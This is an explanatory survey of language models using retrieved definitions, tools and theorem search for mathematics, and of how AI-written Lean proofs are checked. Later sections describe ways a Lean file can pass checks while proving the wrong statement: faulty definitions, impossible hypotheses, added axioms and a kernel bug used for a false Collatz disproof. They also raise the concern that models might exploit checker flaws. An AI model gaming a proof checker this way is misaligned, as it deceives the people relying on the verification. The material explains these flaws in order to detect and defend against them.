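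OpenMath is a standard that lets mathematical programs exchange formulas without losing their meaning. Its dictionaries define symbols such as gcd (greatest common divisor) and record some of their properties. *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (Labre, 2026) built a knowledge base of 1,040 symbols from 156 of these dictionaries and added the best-matching entries to the prompts of three small language models.

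The entry for gcd has a one-line description and three properties. Swapping the numbers doesn't change the result, and with three numbers it doesn't matter which pair is computed first. The third property is gcd(a, b) × lcm(a, b) = a × b, where lcm is the least common multiple.

To find such an entry, a small language model for mathematics reads the problem and lists its concepts, about six per problem, without solving it. This list is the query, rather than the problem's text, because the people and places in a word problem match nothing in OpenMath.

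Two searches rank the symbols against this list. A keyword search finds exact terms such as "factorial", but "GCD" doesn't match an entry that spells the name out. A vector search, like the ones for Lean, handles such cases but also returns symbols that are only loosely related. The system combines the two rankings with the score

0.5/(60 + k) + 0.5/(60 + v),

where k and v are a symbol's positions in the keyword and vector rankings. A symbol that comes first in one and third in the other scores 0.0161, and one that comes second and twentieth scores 0.0143.

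The 50 symbols with the highest scores go to a reranker, a model that reads the problem and one entry together and rates the entry's relevance from 0 to 1. This takes longer than comparing stored vectors, but it can distinguish the gcd of whole numbers from the gcd of polynomials, which OpenMath defines as a different symbol. The system keeps the top three symbols from the combined ranking, or every symbol rated above 0.7 if more than three are. It adds their entries to the language model's prompt, with an instruction to use them if they are relevant.

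An entry can match a problem's topic but lack the fact needed to solve it. To find the gcd of 48 and 18, a model can divide repeatedly: 48 = 2 × 18 + 12, then 18 = 12 + 6, then 12 = 2 × 6, so the gcd is 6. None of the three properties gives this method. But the third property does give the lcm of two numbers whose product is 864 and whose gcd is 6, which is 864/6 = 144. Labre's sample prompt shows only the first two properties.

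### What the definitions changed

Labre used MATH-500, the same 500 competition problems as in the SymCode tests. Only 24.2% of them had a well-matched definition (one the reranker rated 0.5 or higher). For 65.8%, the best rating was below 0.2. The reranker has 600 million parameters, so its ratings are a rough guide to relevance.

The match rate depended on the subject and the wording. Precalculus had the highest rate, 37.5%, because OpenMath covers trigonometric functions well. Geometry had the lowest, 14.6%. The geometry dictionaries describe which points lie on which lines, but they don't define triangles, perimeters or areas. In number theory, three of the five easiest problems had a good match, compared with one of the ten at the next level. The easiest problems tend to name the operation, as in "What is 2004 mod 12?", while many at the next level are stories about ages or earnings.

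The three models had between 2.6 and 9.2 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the definitions helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained for mathematics. Google's general-purpose Gemma2-9B did slightly worse on the full set but improved on the problems with better matches. The smallest model, Gemma2-2B, did worse throughout. With up to five attempts, where one right answer counted as solving the problem, all three improved on the full set.

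Labre concludes that relevant definitions improve accuracy and irrelevant ones reduce it. The results for Gemma2-9B and Qwen fit that conclusion, but Gemma2-2B lost even more accuracy on the problems with better matches. Labre attributes this to the model being too small to use the extra text.

The study's most striking numbers come from very few problems. Labre repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller sets, keeping only problems whose best match passed a given rating threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.9, left 75 problems across seven subjects. The number behind each percentage can be worked out from the published counts, because only one or two fractions fit it.

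| Subject | Model and attempts | Change in points | Net change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen, one | +33.3 | 1 of 3, or 2 of 6 |
| Algebra | Qwen, one | +13.3 | 2 of 15 |
| Precalculus | Gemma2-9B, one | +18.2 | 2 of 11 |
| Precalculus | Gemma2-9B, up to five | −9.1 | −1 of 11 |
| Number theory | Both Gemma models, up to five | −11.1 | −1 of 9 |

Only six geometry problems had a rating of 0.5 or more, so the 33.3-point gain comes from at most six problems. Labre offers explanations for several of these swings, such as a conflict between what a model learned in training and the information in the prompt, but chance can explain a difference of one or two problems just as well. Models also tend to already solve the problems with a very close match, as Labre notes, so a definition has little room to help under the strictest filter.

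### Web search, Python and WolframAlpha in one system

*MATHSENSEI* (Das, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) compares several tools within one system. The system runs one or more of them on a problem, adds their output to the prompt, and then has GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model from OpenAI, write the solution. One tool searches the web for relevant concepts and similar questions. Another asks a language model to list useful facts and formulas from memory. The other two are WolframAlpha and Python with SymPy. The table gives scores on the 5,000 test problems of MATH.

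| Tools, in the order used | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5 |
| Facts from a model's memory | 34.4 |
| Web search | 38.7 |
| WolframAlpha | 42.6 |
| Python | 44.6 |
| Web search, Python | 39.8 |
| WolframAlpha, web search | 45.4 |
| Python, WolframAlpha | 47.6 |
| Web search, Python, WolframAlpha | 46.7 |

Web search alone added 4.2 points, compared with 8.1 for WolframAlpha and 10.1 for Python. Adding web search to Python lowered the score, and adding it to Python and WolframAlpha together lowered it slightly. These results weaken the case for querying a knowledge base in addition to a solver, though the system passed on raw search results without filtering out irrelevant ones.

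Scores were lower with poor information than with none. When an older model, text-davinci-002, supplied the facts, the score fell to 22.8%. On GSM8K, where there is little to look up, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 77.0% of problems without tools, 61.7% with WolframAlpha and 56.0% with web search.

Web search helped when it supplied a formula and an example of when to use it. One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of NINE. Both the chain-of-thought solution and the Python program computed 4! = 24, which counts the two Ns as different letters. The web search returned a similar question about the word BANANA and the formula for repeated letters. With those in the prompt, the model divided by 2! and got the correct answer, 12. Python had calculated 4! correctly, so the error was in choosing the formula, which is the kind of error Meadows, James and Freitas expected a knowledge base to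 fix.

The model also made mistakes when using WolframAlpha. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ⋯ + 2007, it sent the sum with every sign reversed and reported −1004 instead of 1004. Another problem was to write −2x² − 20x − 53 in the form a(x + d)² + e and find a + d + e. WolframAlpha correctly returned −2(x + 5)² − 3, but the model took d to be −5 instead of 5 and answered −10 instead of 0.

Das and colleagues also sorted 106 sampled errors from the version with Python. In 51 cases the code did not run. In 48 it ran but the reasoning behind it was wrong, and in the other 7 the program gave the right output and the model then changed it. Better knowledge could plausibly prevent some of the 48. Having a model correct the code that did not run raised the overall score only from 44.6% to 44.8%, so many of those programs probably had other mistakes too.

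Intermediate algebra was an exception to Python's lead, with WolframAlpha scoring 31.5% and Python 21.1%. In 14 of the 15 errors sampled, the code failed to run. Newer models write far better code than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so WolframAlpha's advantage may no longer hold.

### Giving a model the right lemmas

A model may fail because the search engine didn't find the right fact or because the model couldn't use the fact it was given. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) removed the first problem by giving models the lemmas from the published proofs. In each of its 34 tasks, drawn from 11 robotics papers, the model gets a description of a route-planning algorithm and must prove that the algorithm's routes cost at most a certain multiple (the approximation ratio) of the best possible cost.

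The simplest example in the paper is the travelling salesman problem, which is to visit every stop and return by the cheapest route. One algorithm first builds the cheapest network of links that joins all the stops. It then pairs up the stops that have an odd number of links, again as cheaply as possible. Finally, it walks along every link and skips stops it has already visited. The proof needs three lemmas:

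- The network costs no more than the best tour, because removing one link from that tour leaves a network joining all the stops.
- The pairing costs at most half as much as the best tour, because the tour can be cut down to two different pairings of those stops, and the cheaper one costs at most half.
- Skipping a stop never adds cost, because a direct trip is never longer than a detour.

Together, the lemmas show that the route is at most 3/2 times as long as the best tour. The third lemma holds only if a direct road is never longer than a detour. Otherwise, skipping a stop can lengthen the route, and the bound may fail.

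Yang and colleagues removed the names of all known problems and algorithms, because a famous name could prompt a model to reproduce a proof from memory. They tested four models with and without the lemmas, and with and without the correct ratio. The table gives the number of successful proofs out of 34.

| Model | No help | Lemmas | Ratio | Lemmas and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 17 |
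| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Lemmas raised the total from 21 successes in 136 attempts to 48. Qwen3.5, an open model, went from last place to first, so it could use the lemmas but seldom came up with them itself. GPT-5.2 gained only two proofs. The last two columns use an easier standard, since a model given the ratio only has to get the reasoning right. GPT-5.2 both took the test and graded it, although people checked some of its judgments.

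The lemmas came from the proof the model was supposed to find, so a search engine is unlikely to supply a better set. Even so, 88 of the 136 attempts failed. Yang and colleagues found that models often used a lemma without checking its conditions. Some took a proposition to guarantee that each stretch of a route covers a minimum number of new grid cells, then added these minimums without justification. Others treated a robot routing problem with extra constraints as an ordinary travelling salesman problem. With lemmas in the prompt, the number of unsupported inferences fell only from 160 to 136.

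All four models are from late 2025 or early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Learning from similar problems

A solved problem, like the BANANA question, contains both facts and an example of how to use them. *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (Sultan, Stern and Shahaf, 2025) applied this idea to 6,981 school geometry problems with formal proofs. Each proof uses theorems from a dictionary of 196.

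The system first replaces names and numbers with placeholders, so that "angle ABC is 40°" and "angle PQR is 75°" become the same condition. It then compares two problems by their diagrams, their conditions and the quantity they ask for. The similarity of two sets of conditions is the number they share divided by the number of distinct conditions in the two sets. If each problem has three conditions and two are the same, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A small neural network, trained on 655,000 pairs of problems, uses these comparisons to predict how similar the proofs will be.

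The prompt contains the five most similar problems with their proofs, and a shorter dictionary of only the theorems used in the 100 most similar problems. This dictionary averages 27 theorems, and for 96% of test problems it includes every theorem in the known proof. A dictionary built from 100 random problems averages 67 theorems but includes every theorem in the known proof for only 88% of test problems.

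A verifier built on Z3 then checks the model's proof and reports the first error, and the model can make more attempts. The table compares two setups on 50 problems, one with random examples and the full dictionary and the other with similar examples and the shorter dictionary.

| Model | First attempt, random / similar (%) | Three runs with feedback, random / similar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10 / 48 | 52 / 80 |
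| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 / 48 | 72 / 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 / 60 | 78 / 86 |
| GPT-5 | 44 / 64 | 88 / 96 |

Similar examples helped every model, but the gain was much smaller once the verifier had given feedback over several attempts. For GPT-5 and Claude, the gain shrank to 8 percentage points, or four problems. The verifier and the examples seem to correct some of the same mistakes.

Both the examples and the shorter dictionary mattered. With similar examples and the full dictionary, Claude solved 42% of problems on its first attempt. It solved 60% when the dictionary was shortened to theorems from similar problems, but only 36% when it was a random selection of the same length. Shortening the dictionary therefore helped only when it kept the relevant theorems.

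Most errors were in how the model wrote a theorem's name or arguments, and feedback usually fixed these. The rarest error was applying a theorem without first establishing its premises, but it often persisted even after the verifier named the missing premise. Given similar problems, o1 found the correct numerical answer to all 50 problems at some point but a valid proof for only 40.

Choosing a useful example automatically is harder when problems don't have such a regular format. In an experiment in *MathNet* (2026), experts chose related problems as examples for 35 competition problems. GPT-5's score rose from 76.8% to 86.6%, a gain equivalent to three or four problems, but Gemini 3 Pro did no better than without examples. Retrieval by vector similarity was less consistent because it sometimes returned problems that looked related but needed a different approach.

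### Searching for theorems in research papers

No library like Mathlib covers most of what research mathematicians know. The results are in millions of papers, and ordinary search engines return whole documents. The title and abstract may not mention a lemma on page 30.

For *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) collected 9.2 million statements, nearly all from preprints. Because encoders handle dense notation badly, a language model wrote a short description of each statement in plain English, and an encoder turned the descriptions into vectors. With the same small encoder, the right theorem was among the first 20 results for 25.2% of queries when the system used descriptions, and for 9.0% when it used the original formulas.

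Three mathematicians wrote most of the 111 test queries by describing theorems from memory. With a larger encoder, the system returned the correct theorem in its first 20 results for 45.0% of the queries, compared with 27.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.8% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. Gemini and ChatGPT scored lower partly because they tended to list several theorems from one paper before moving to the next. They also sometimes gave the correct paper with the wrong theorem number, which counted as a miss.

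The search missed more than half of the theorems even though the person asking knew exactly what to look for. A model partway through a proof can often describe the result it needs only roughly. The size of the collection is part of the difficulty. With only 7,356 statements and a subset of the queries, the same method found 73.7%.

Alexander and colleagues also give one case in which the search corrected an answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 a research question about how certain families of surfaces can degenerate. Without the search, Claude confidently answered that the limiting surfaces must all keep a particular structure. When it could use the search, it found papers describing limits that lose that structure and answered correctly, citing numbered theorems.

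A theorem copied out of a paper may also be impossible to understand if, for example, it ends "then A is complete" and the paper defined A two pages earlier. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a search engine designed to fix this. A language model extracts each statement along with the earlier statements it depends on. The system then rewrites them in order, starting with those that depend on no others, so that each later statement can include the definitions it needs. The collection has 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. The paper describes how the system was built but doesn't measure how often it finds the right theorem.

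*Re²Math* (2026) tests whether a system can find a published theorem that justifies a step in a research proof. The theorem can come from a source other than the one the original author cited, because another paper may prove the same result. To compare models fairly, the test gives every model the same search service and a fixed budget.

### Searching before or during the reasoning

Labre's system and the geometry system both search once, before the model starts to reason. This is simple and takes little compute, but the query can contain only what the problem states. A model that can search while it reasons can also look up facts that turn out to be needed partway through.

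Early attempts to let the model choose its tools gave little benefit. In one version of Das and colleagues' system, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose its next tool after seeing the previous result. This version solved 48.9% of about 3,100 MATH problems, compared with 50.7% for a version that always ran Python and then WolframAlpha. The comparison excluded problems on which the first version never reached an answer, which favored that version.

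*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs - but mostly if it's not used* (2026) compares two setups on mathematics problems: putting retrieved information in the prompt from the start, and letting the model search for a formula, a definition or a related problem at any point. A possible explanation for the finding in the title is that models tend to skip the search on problems they can already solve, so not searching is a sign that the answer will be right.

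In February 2026, Wolfram's *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* proposed a closer connection, called computation-augmented generation. Software would insert results from Wolfram's systems into a model's text as the model produces it. Unlike ordinary retrieval, which can insert only existing passages, computation can produce facts that appear in no document. Wolfram's company sells these systems, and the proposal includes no measurements. The nearest evidence is the 8-point gain from WolframAlpha in MathSensei, which came from an old model and a single query sent before the model wrote the solution.

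The clearest example of repeated searching is in research mathematics. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe Rethlas, an agent that runs on GPT-5.4 and searches an early version of Matlas as it works. They gave it a question that D. D. Anderson published in 2014 about rings, which are systems in which one can add, subtract and multiply. The question concerns shrinking sequences of ideals, which are special subsets of a ring. In a quasi-complete ring, every such sequence gets as close as one likes to the part its members have in common. In a weakly quasi-complete ring, this has to hold only for sequences whose common part is zero. Anderson asked whether the weaker property implies the stronger one for an important class of rings.

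Rethlas first searched for the question itself, and the papers it found led to a simpler goal. Setting every element of an ideal to zero gives a smaller ring, called a quotient, and every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete. The answer to Anderson's question would therefore be no if some weakly quasi-complete ring had a quotient that was not weakly quasi-complete.

Rethlas's next query stated that such a ring exists, with a specific quotient. The query led to research on how a ring relates to its completion, a larger ring that fills in its gaps. Rethlas drafted three plans, two of which failed. While working on them, it kept reading in the same area and found a theorem by Jensen that describes which rings can be the completion of a ring of the kind it needed. It then chose a suitable completion, made of power series in x, y and z with x² = yz, and checked that it met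 the conditions of Jensen's theorem, so the answer to Anderson's question is no. The whole search took about 45 minutes.

Ju and colleagues say that Jensen's theorem isn't obviously related to the problem and would be hard for a non-expert to find. A single search using Anderson's wording would probably have missed it, because the useful query relied on a reformulation drawn from the earlier results. This is only one success, and it doesn't show how well Rethlas would have done with ordinary web search alone, which it could also use.

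When Rethlas finds a promising theorem, its instructions require it to check that the theorem applies to the current problem. It must look up the definitions in the source paper and note any term that the paper and the problem use differently. It must also read the proof for techniques it could reuse. A separate agent then checks that each cited theorem exists and that its conditions hold. This agent is also a language model, so it can make the same mistakes.

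*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures and allows them to search the web. A model that finds a conjecture is already settled must cite the source, say whether the published result is essentially identical or only related, and explain how it settles the conjecture as stated.

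## Checking the finished proof

A proof assistant rejects an argument with a gap even if it sounds convincing, while a language model reviewing the same proof, as in Rethlas, might miss the gap. But Lean certifies only that a formal statement follows from the given definitions and axioms, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem.

### The axioms behind a checked theorem

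Most mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms, and everything else in Mathlib is a definition or a proof. The first axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

These axioms are slightly stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when ZFC is still free of contradiction after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that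 extended set theory.

### A checked proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are three ways to write a Lean file that appears to prove it and doesn't:

| Flaw | What the file proves | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | The file defines a prime as a number that 2 does not divide, so n = 1 + (n − 1) is enough | Read the definition |
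| Impossible hypothesis | The theorem covers only those n that are even, greater than 2 and prime, and there are none | Read the hypotheses |
| Added axiom | The file assumes the conjecture as an axiom and then cites it | List the axioms |

Lean accepts all three files, and the reasoning in each is valid. Only the third leaves a trace that a program can find, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

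*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one appears to prove that 1 is prime, and one is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4. All seven build successfully. Checking which axioms each proof uses exposes two of the six tricks. Another switches off Lean's kernel, so it fails only when a checker rechecks the compiled proof. The remaining three change a definition or a type, and they pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel.

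Mistakes that make a theorem false tend to surface when the proof fails. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena. In his two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The statement compiles, but no proof of it ever will. But mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove can go unnoticed, because the proof then succeeds.

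### Four questions about AI-written code

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", so the reader should guard against tricks as well as honest mistakes. Buzzard asks four questions about such a proof. The first is whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in English, and the second is whether all the files compile. The third is whether they really establish that statement, and the fourth is whether they do so without relying on a flaw in Lean's kernel.

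An OpenAI release on 6 October 2026 prompted Buzzard's post. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes results from an internal model, each of which took on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error.

Of the 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a weaker result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and some formalizations seem to have been unfinished. The 13% covers only missing statements and does not measure how often the other files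 mistranslate the statements they contain.

An expert can usually compare a short statement with its English version in a few minutes. The comparison is harder when Mathlib lacks the concepts the statement uses. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every finite group of a certain basic kind. The Lean statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

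He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes sense because the list has to be complete. If a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to cover groups it shouldn't, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

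Compiling a very large proof can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he would make no claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since a Lean file is a program and could in theory delete his files.

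A tool called comparator addresses the last two questions. It starts from a short "challenge" file that states the theorem, imports only Mathlib and has "sorry" in place of a proof. It then checks that the long file proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the proof through one or more kernels. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet run all these tests on many of OpenAI's papers, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

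### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question became urgent in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel in a different programming language.

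*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong. Lean users define new types of object by listing the ways to build them. When one type appears inside another, as with a tree whose branches are a list of trees, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Some parameters were missing from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked them. Putting a meaningless expression in place of one of these parameters was enough to prove "False", from which any statement follows, including the Collatz conjecture.

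Lean's ordinary input language would have rejected the expression, so the file used code that sends definitions directly to the kernel. Nanoda did check that spot, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False, and the Lean team had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, questioned Lean's practice of storing a complete record of every proof so that other programs can check it again. These records take up a lot of memory. Isabelle avoids storing them by letting only a small protected part of the program create theorems. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and in this case the second checker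 had failed too.

Two days later de Moura had some evidence for the other side. An AI specialized in cybersecurity, run by a researcher at OpenAI, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. People had gone looking for these bugs, so Paulson's observation about real incidents still holds. But these results suggest that two kernels seldom share a flaw if both are up to date.

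*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a kernel called con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that everything the kernel accepts holds in a model built from sets, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which is a little circular, and the argument assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Compiler bugs are also still possible, so the Lean developers produced a second version in another language.

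AI models make the problem worse because they are good at finding bugs and might exploit one instead of writing a difficult proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers the second worry theoretical so far, since he had seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

### Seventeen million lines

The largest test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consists of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines. There was no paper, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

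For this theorem, the first question was the easy one, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had examined it long before. The zeta function ζ takes a complex number s and returns another. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is that, for every complex s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial" zeros, and the formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

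Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the machine checks with Claude Code and published the results the same day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Every file compiled, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. His copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which matters because an altered copy could have defined the zeta function differently. Nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because it didn't support one of the types used.

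Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on other machines. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Several kernels had accepted the proof from an exported file that contains only data, so hidden code in the Lean sources could not have affected those checks.

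Checking the proof settled within a day whether the theorem is true, but understanding why it is true will take much longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of AI models, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and its second draft is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements. It proves none of these outright, so readers still depend on the Lean code for them.

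### The written proof and the Lean proof

OpenAI released its October results in the opposite form, as readable papers, nearly half of them with Lean code. It is tempting to conclude that the Lean check covers the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a small example why it may not. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and adds that both factors are nonnegative, which fails for x = 0. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had certified the theorem, and the written argument was as wrong as before.

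They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning the speed becomes infinite at some point. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

The reason is that the two proofs use different methods. Both add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair k of whole numbers. The paper's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean proof's shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which requires one more derivative. Both sums are finite, so the Lean argument is sound, but it proves the final theorem without using the paper's stronger bound, so it provides no evidence for that bound. An estimate about pressure also differs in both form and proof.

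Bastounis and colleagues argue that referees have to read the paper like any other, not that it is wrong. A sign error like the one behind the three retractions could remain in a paper whose main theorem Lean has checked.

The meaning of the Navier–Stokes result was also in dispute, even though the statement was right. The official prize problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, includes a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a contrived force to cause the blow-up. As Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most specialists had been thinking about a fluid without one. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. By 20 November there was also a proposed proof of blow-up without a force, which Torres describes as readable but incomplete.

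Credit was a third problem, because Lean's output doesn't show who had an idea first. OpenAI's proof builds on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. On 7 September two mathematicians used the same method, with AI, to prove blow-up for a fluid without friction. OpenAI finished its proof for the full equations less than a day later, and the timing led to a heated dispute.

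### Mathematicians formalizing their own papers

A paper's author can more easily judge whether Lean code matches the paper. Mitchell Taylor, who works in analysis, describes this in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). In February 2026 a collaborator suggested having language models formalize their joint papers, and within a month two of them were in Lean. Taylor had taken a Lean course the previous autumn and calls himself probably its worst student, but about ten hours of class were enough for him to check that his theorems were stated correctly.

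He has the model write everything, with little human input, when he wants to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. To explore the structure of a long proof or a whole field, he prefers to have a person guide the definitions and statements while the model does the rest.

The first benefit Taylor describes comes before publication. A hundred-page paper on differential equations typically has five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has checked one part, the authors can treat it as settled and take more risks with the others. Taylor is an enthusiast and doesn't count how often the models got a statement wrong, but more than a dozen people in his research community have now verified papers this way.

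Formalizing for a shared library is more demanding, since other people will build on the definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support that goal but warn that rushing could do lasting damage. According to de Moura, by October Mathlib had 2.5 million lines and one AI-assisted project for a single theorem had more than 50 million, a size that current independent kernels can't keep up with. Reading the definitions takes even longer than running the kernels.

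### Compared with a CAS answer or a numerical check

The polynomial from the Navier–Stokes paper's opening example shows how the three kinds of check differ. A numerical test is the quickest way to reject the wrong factorization, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1)² is −1. SymPy can find the right factorization, but it returns only the answer. Lean can then confirm that answer by multiplying out the factors, and prove that the product is never negative when x ≥ −1.

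Factoring and integrating suit this division of labor because their answers are easy to check once found. Many other CAS answers are hard to check. When WolframAlpha returned a wrong limit in the ASyMOB study, there was no derivation to inspect. A claim that an equation has no other solutions is also hard to confirm from the answer alone. Trusting such an answer means trusting every rule the CAS applied, whereas a Lean proof of any length depends only on the kernel, the axioms and the statement.

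Numerical checks can refute a general claim but can't prove one that covers infinitely many cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1681 = 41². The October release included a more serious case, that of Landau–Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function, and they would contradict what mathematicians expect about the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that numerical checks had made such zeros seem unlikely for years, but that nobody could rule them out until OpenAI's model found a proof. Mathematicians working with AI then shortened the argument, in one version to three pages, which a person can read and check without Lean.

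Numerical checks are most useful for the question Lean leaves to people, which is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Listing the numbers up to 20 that satisfy the wrong definition of "prime" in the Goldbach file gives 1, 9 and 15 among others, which makes the mistake obvious. A search for an even prime greater than 2 finds nothing, which strongly suggests that the theorem's hypotheses cannot be satisfied. A program that tries small values in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from zero, finds the counterexample on its first attempt.
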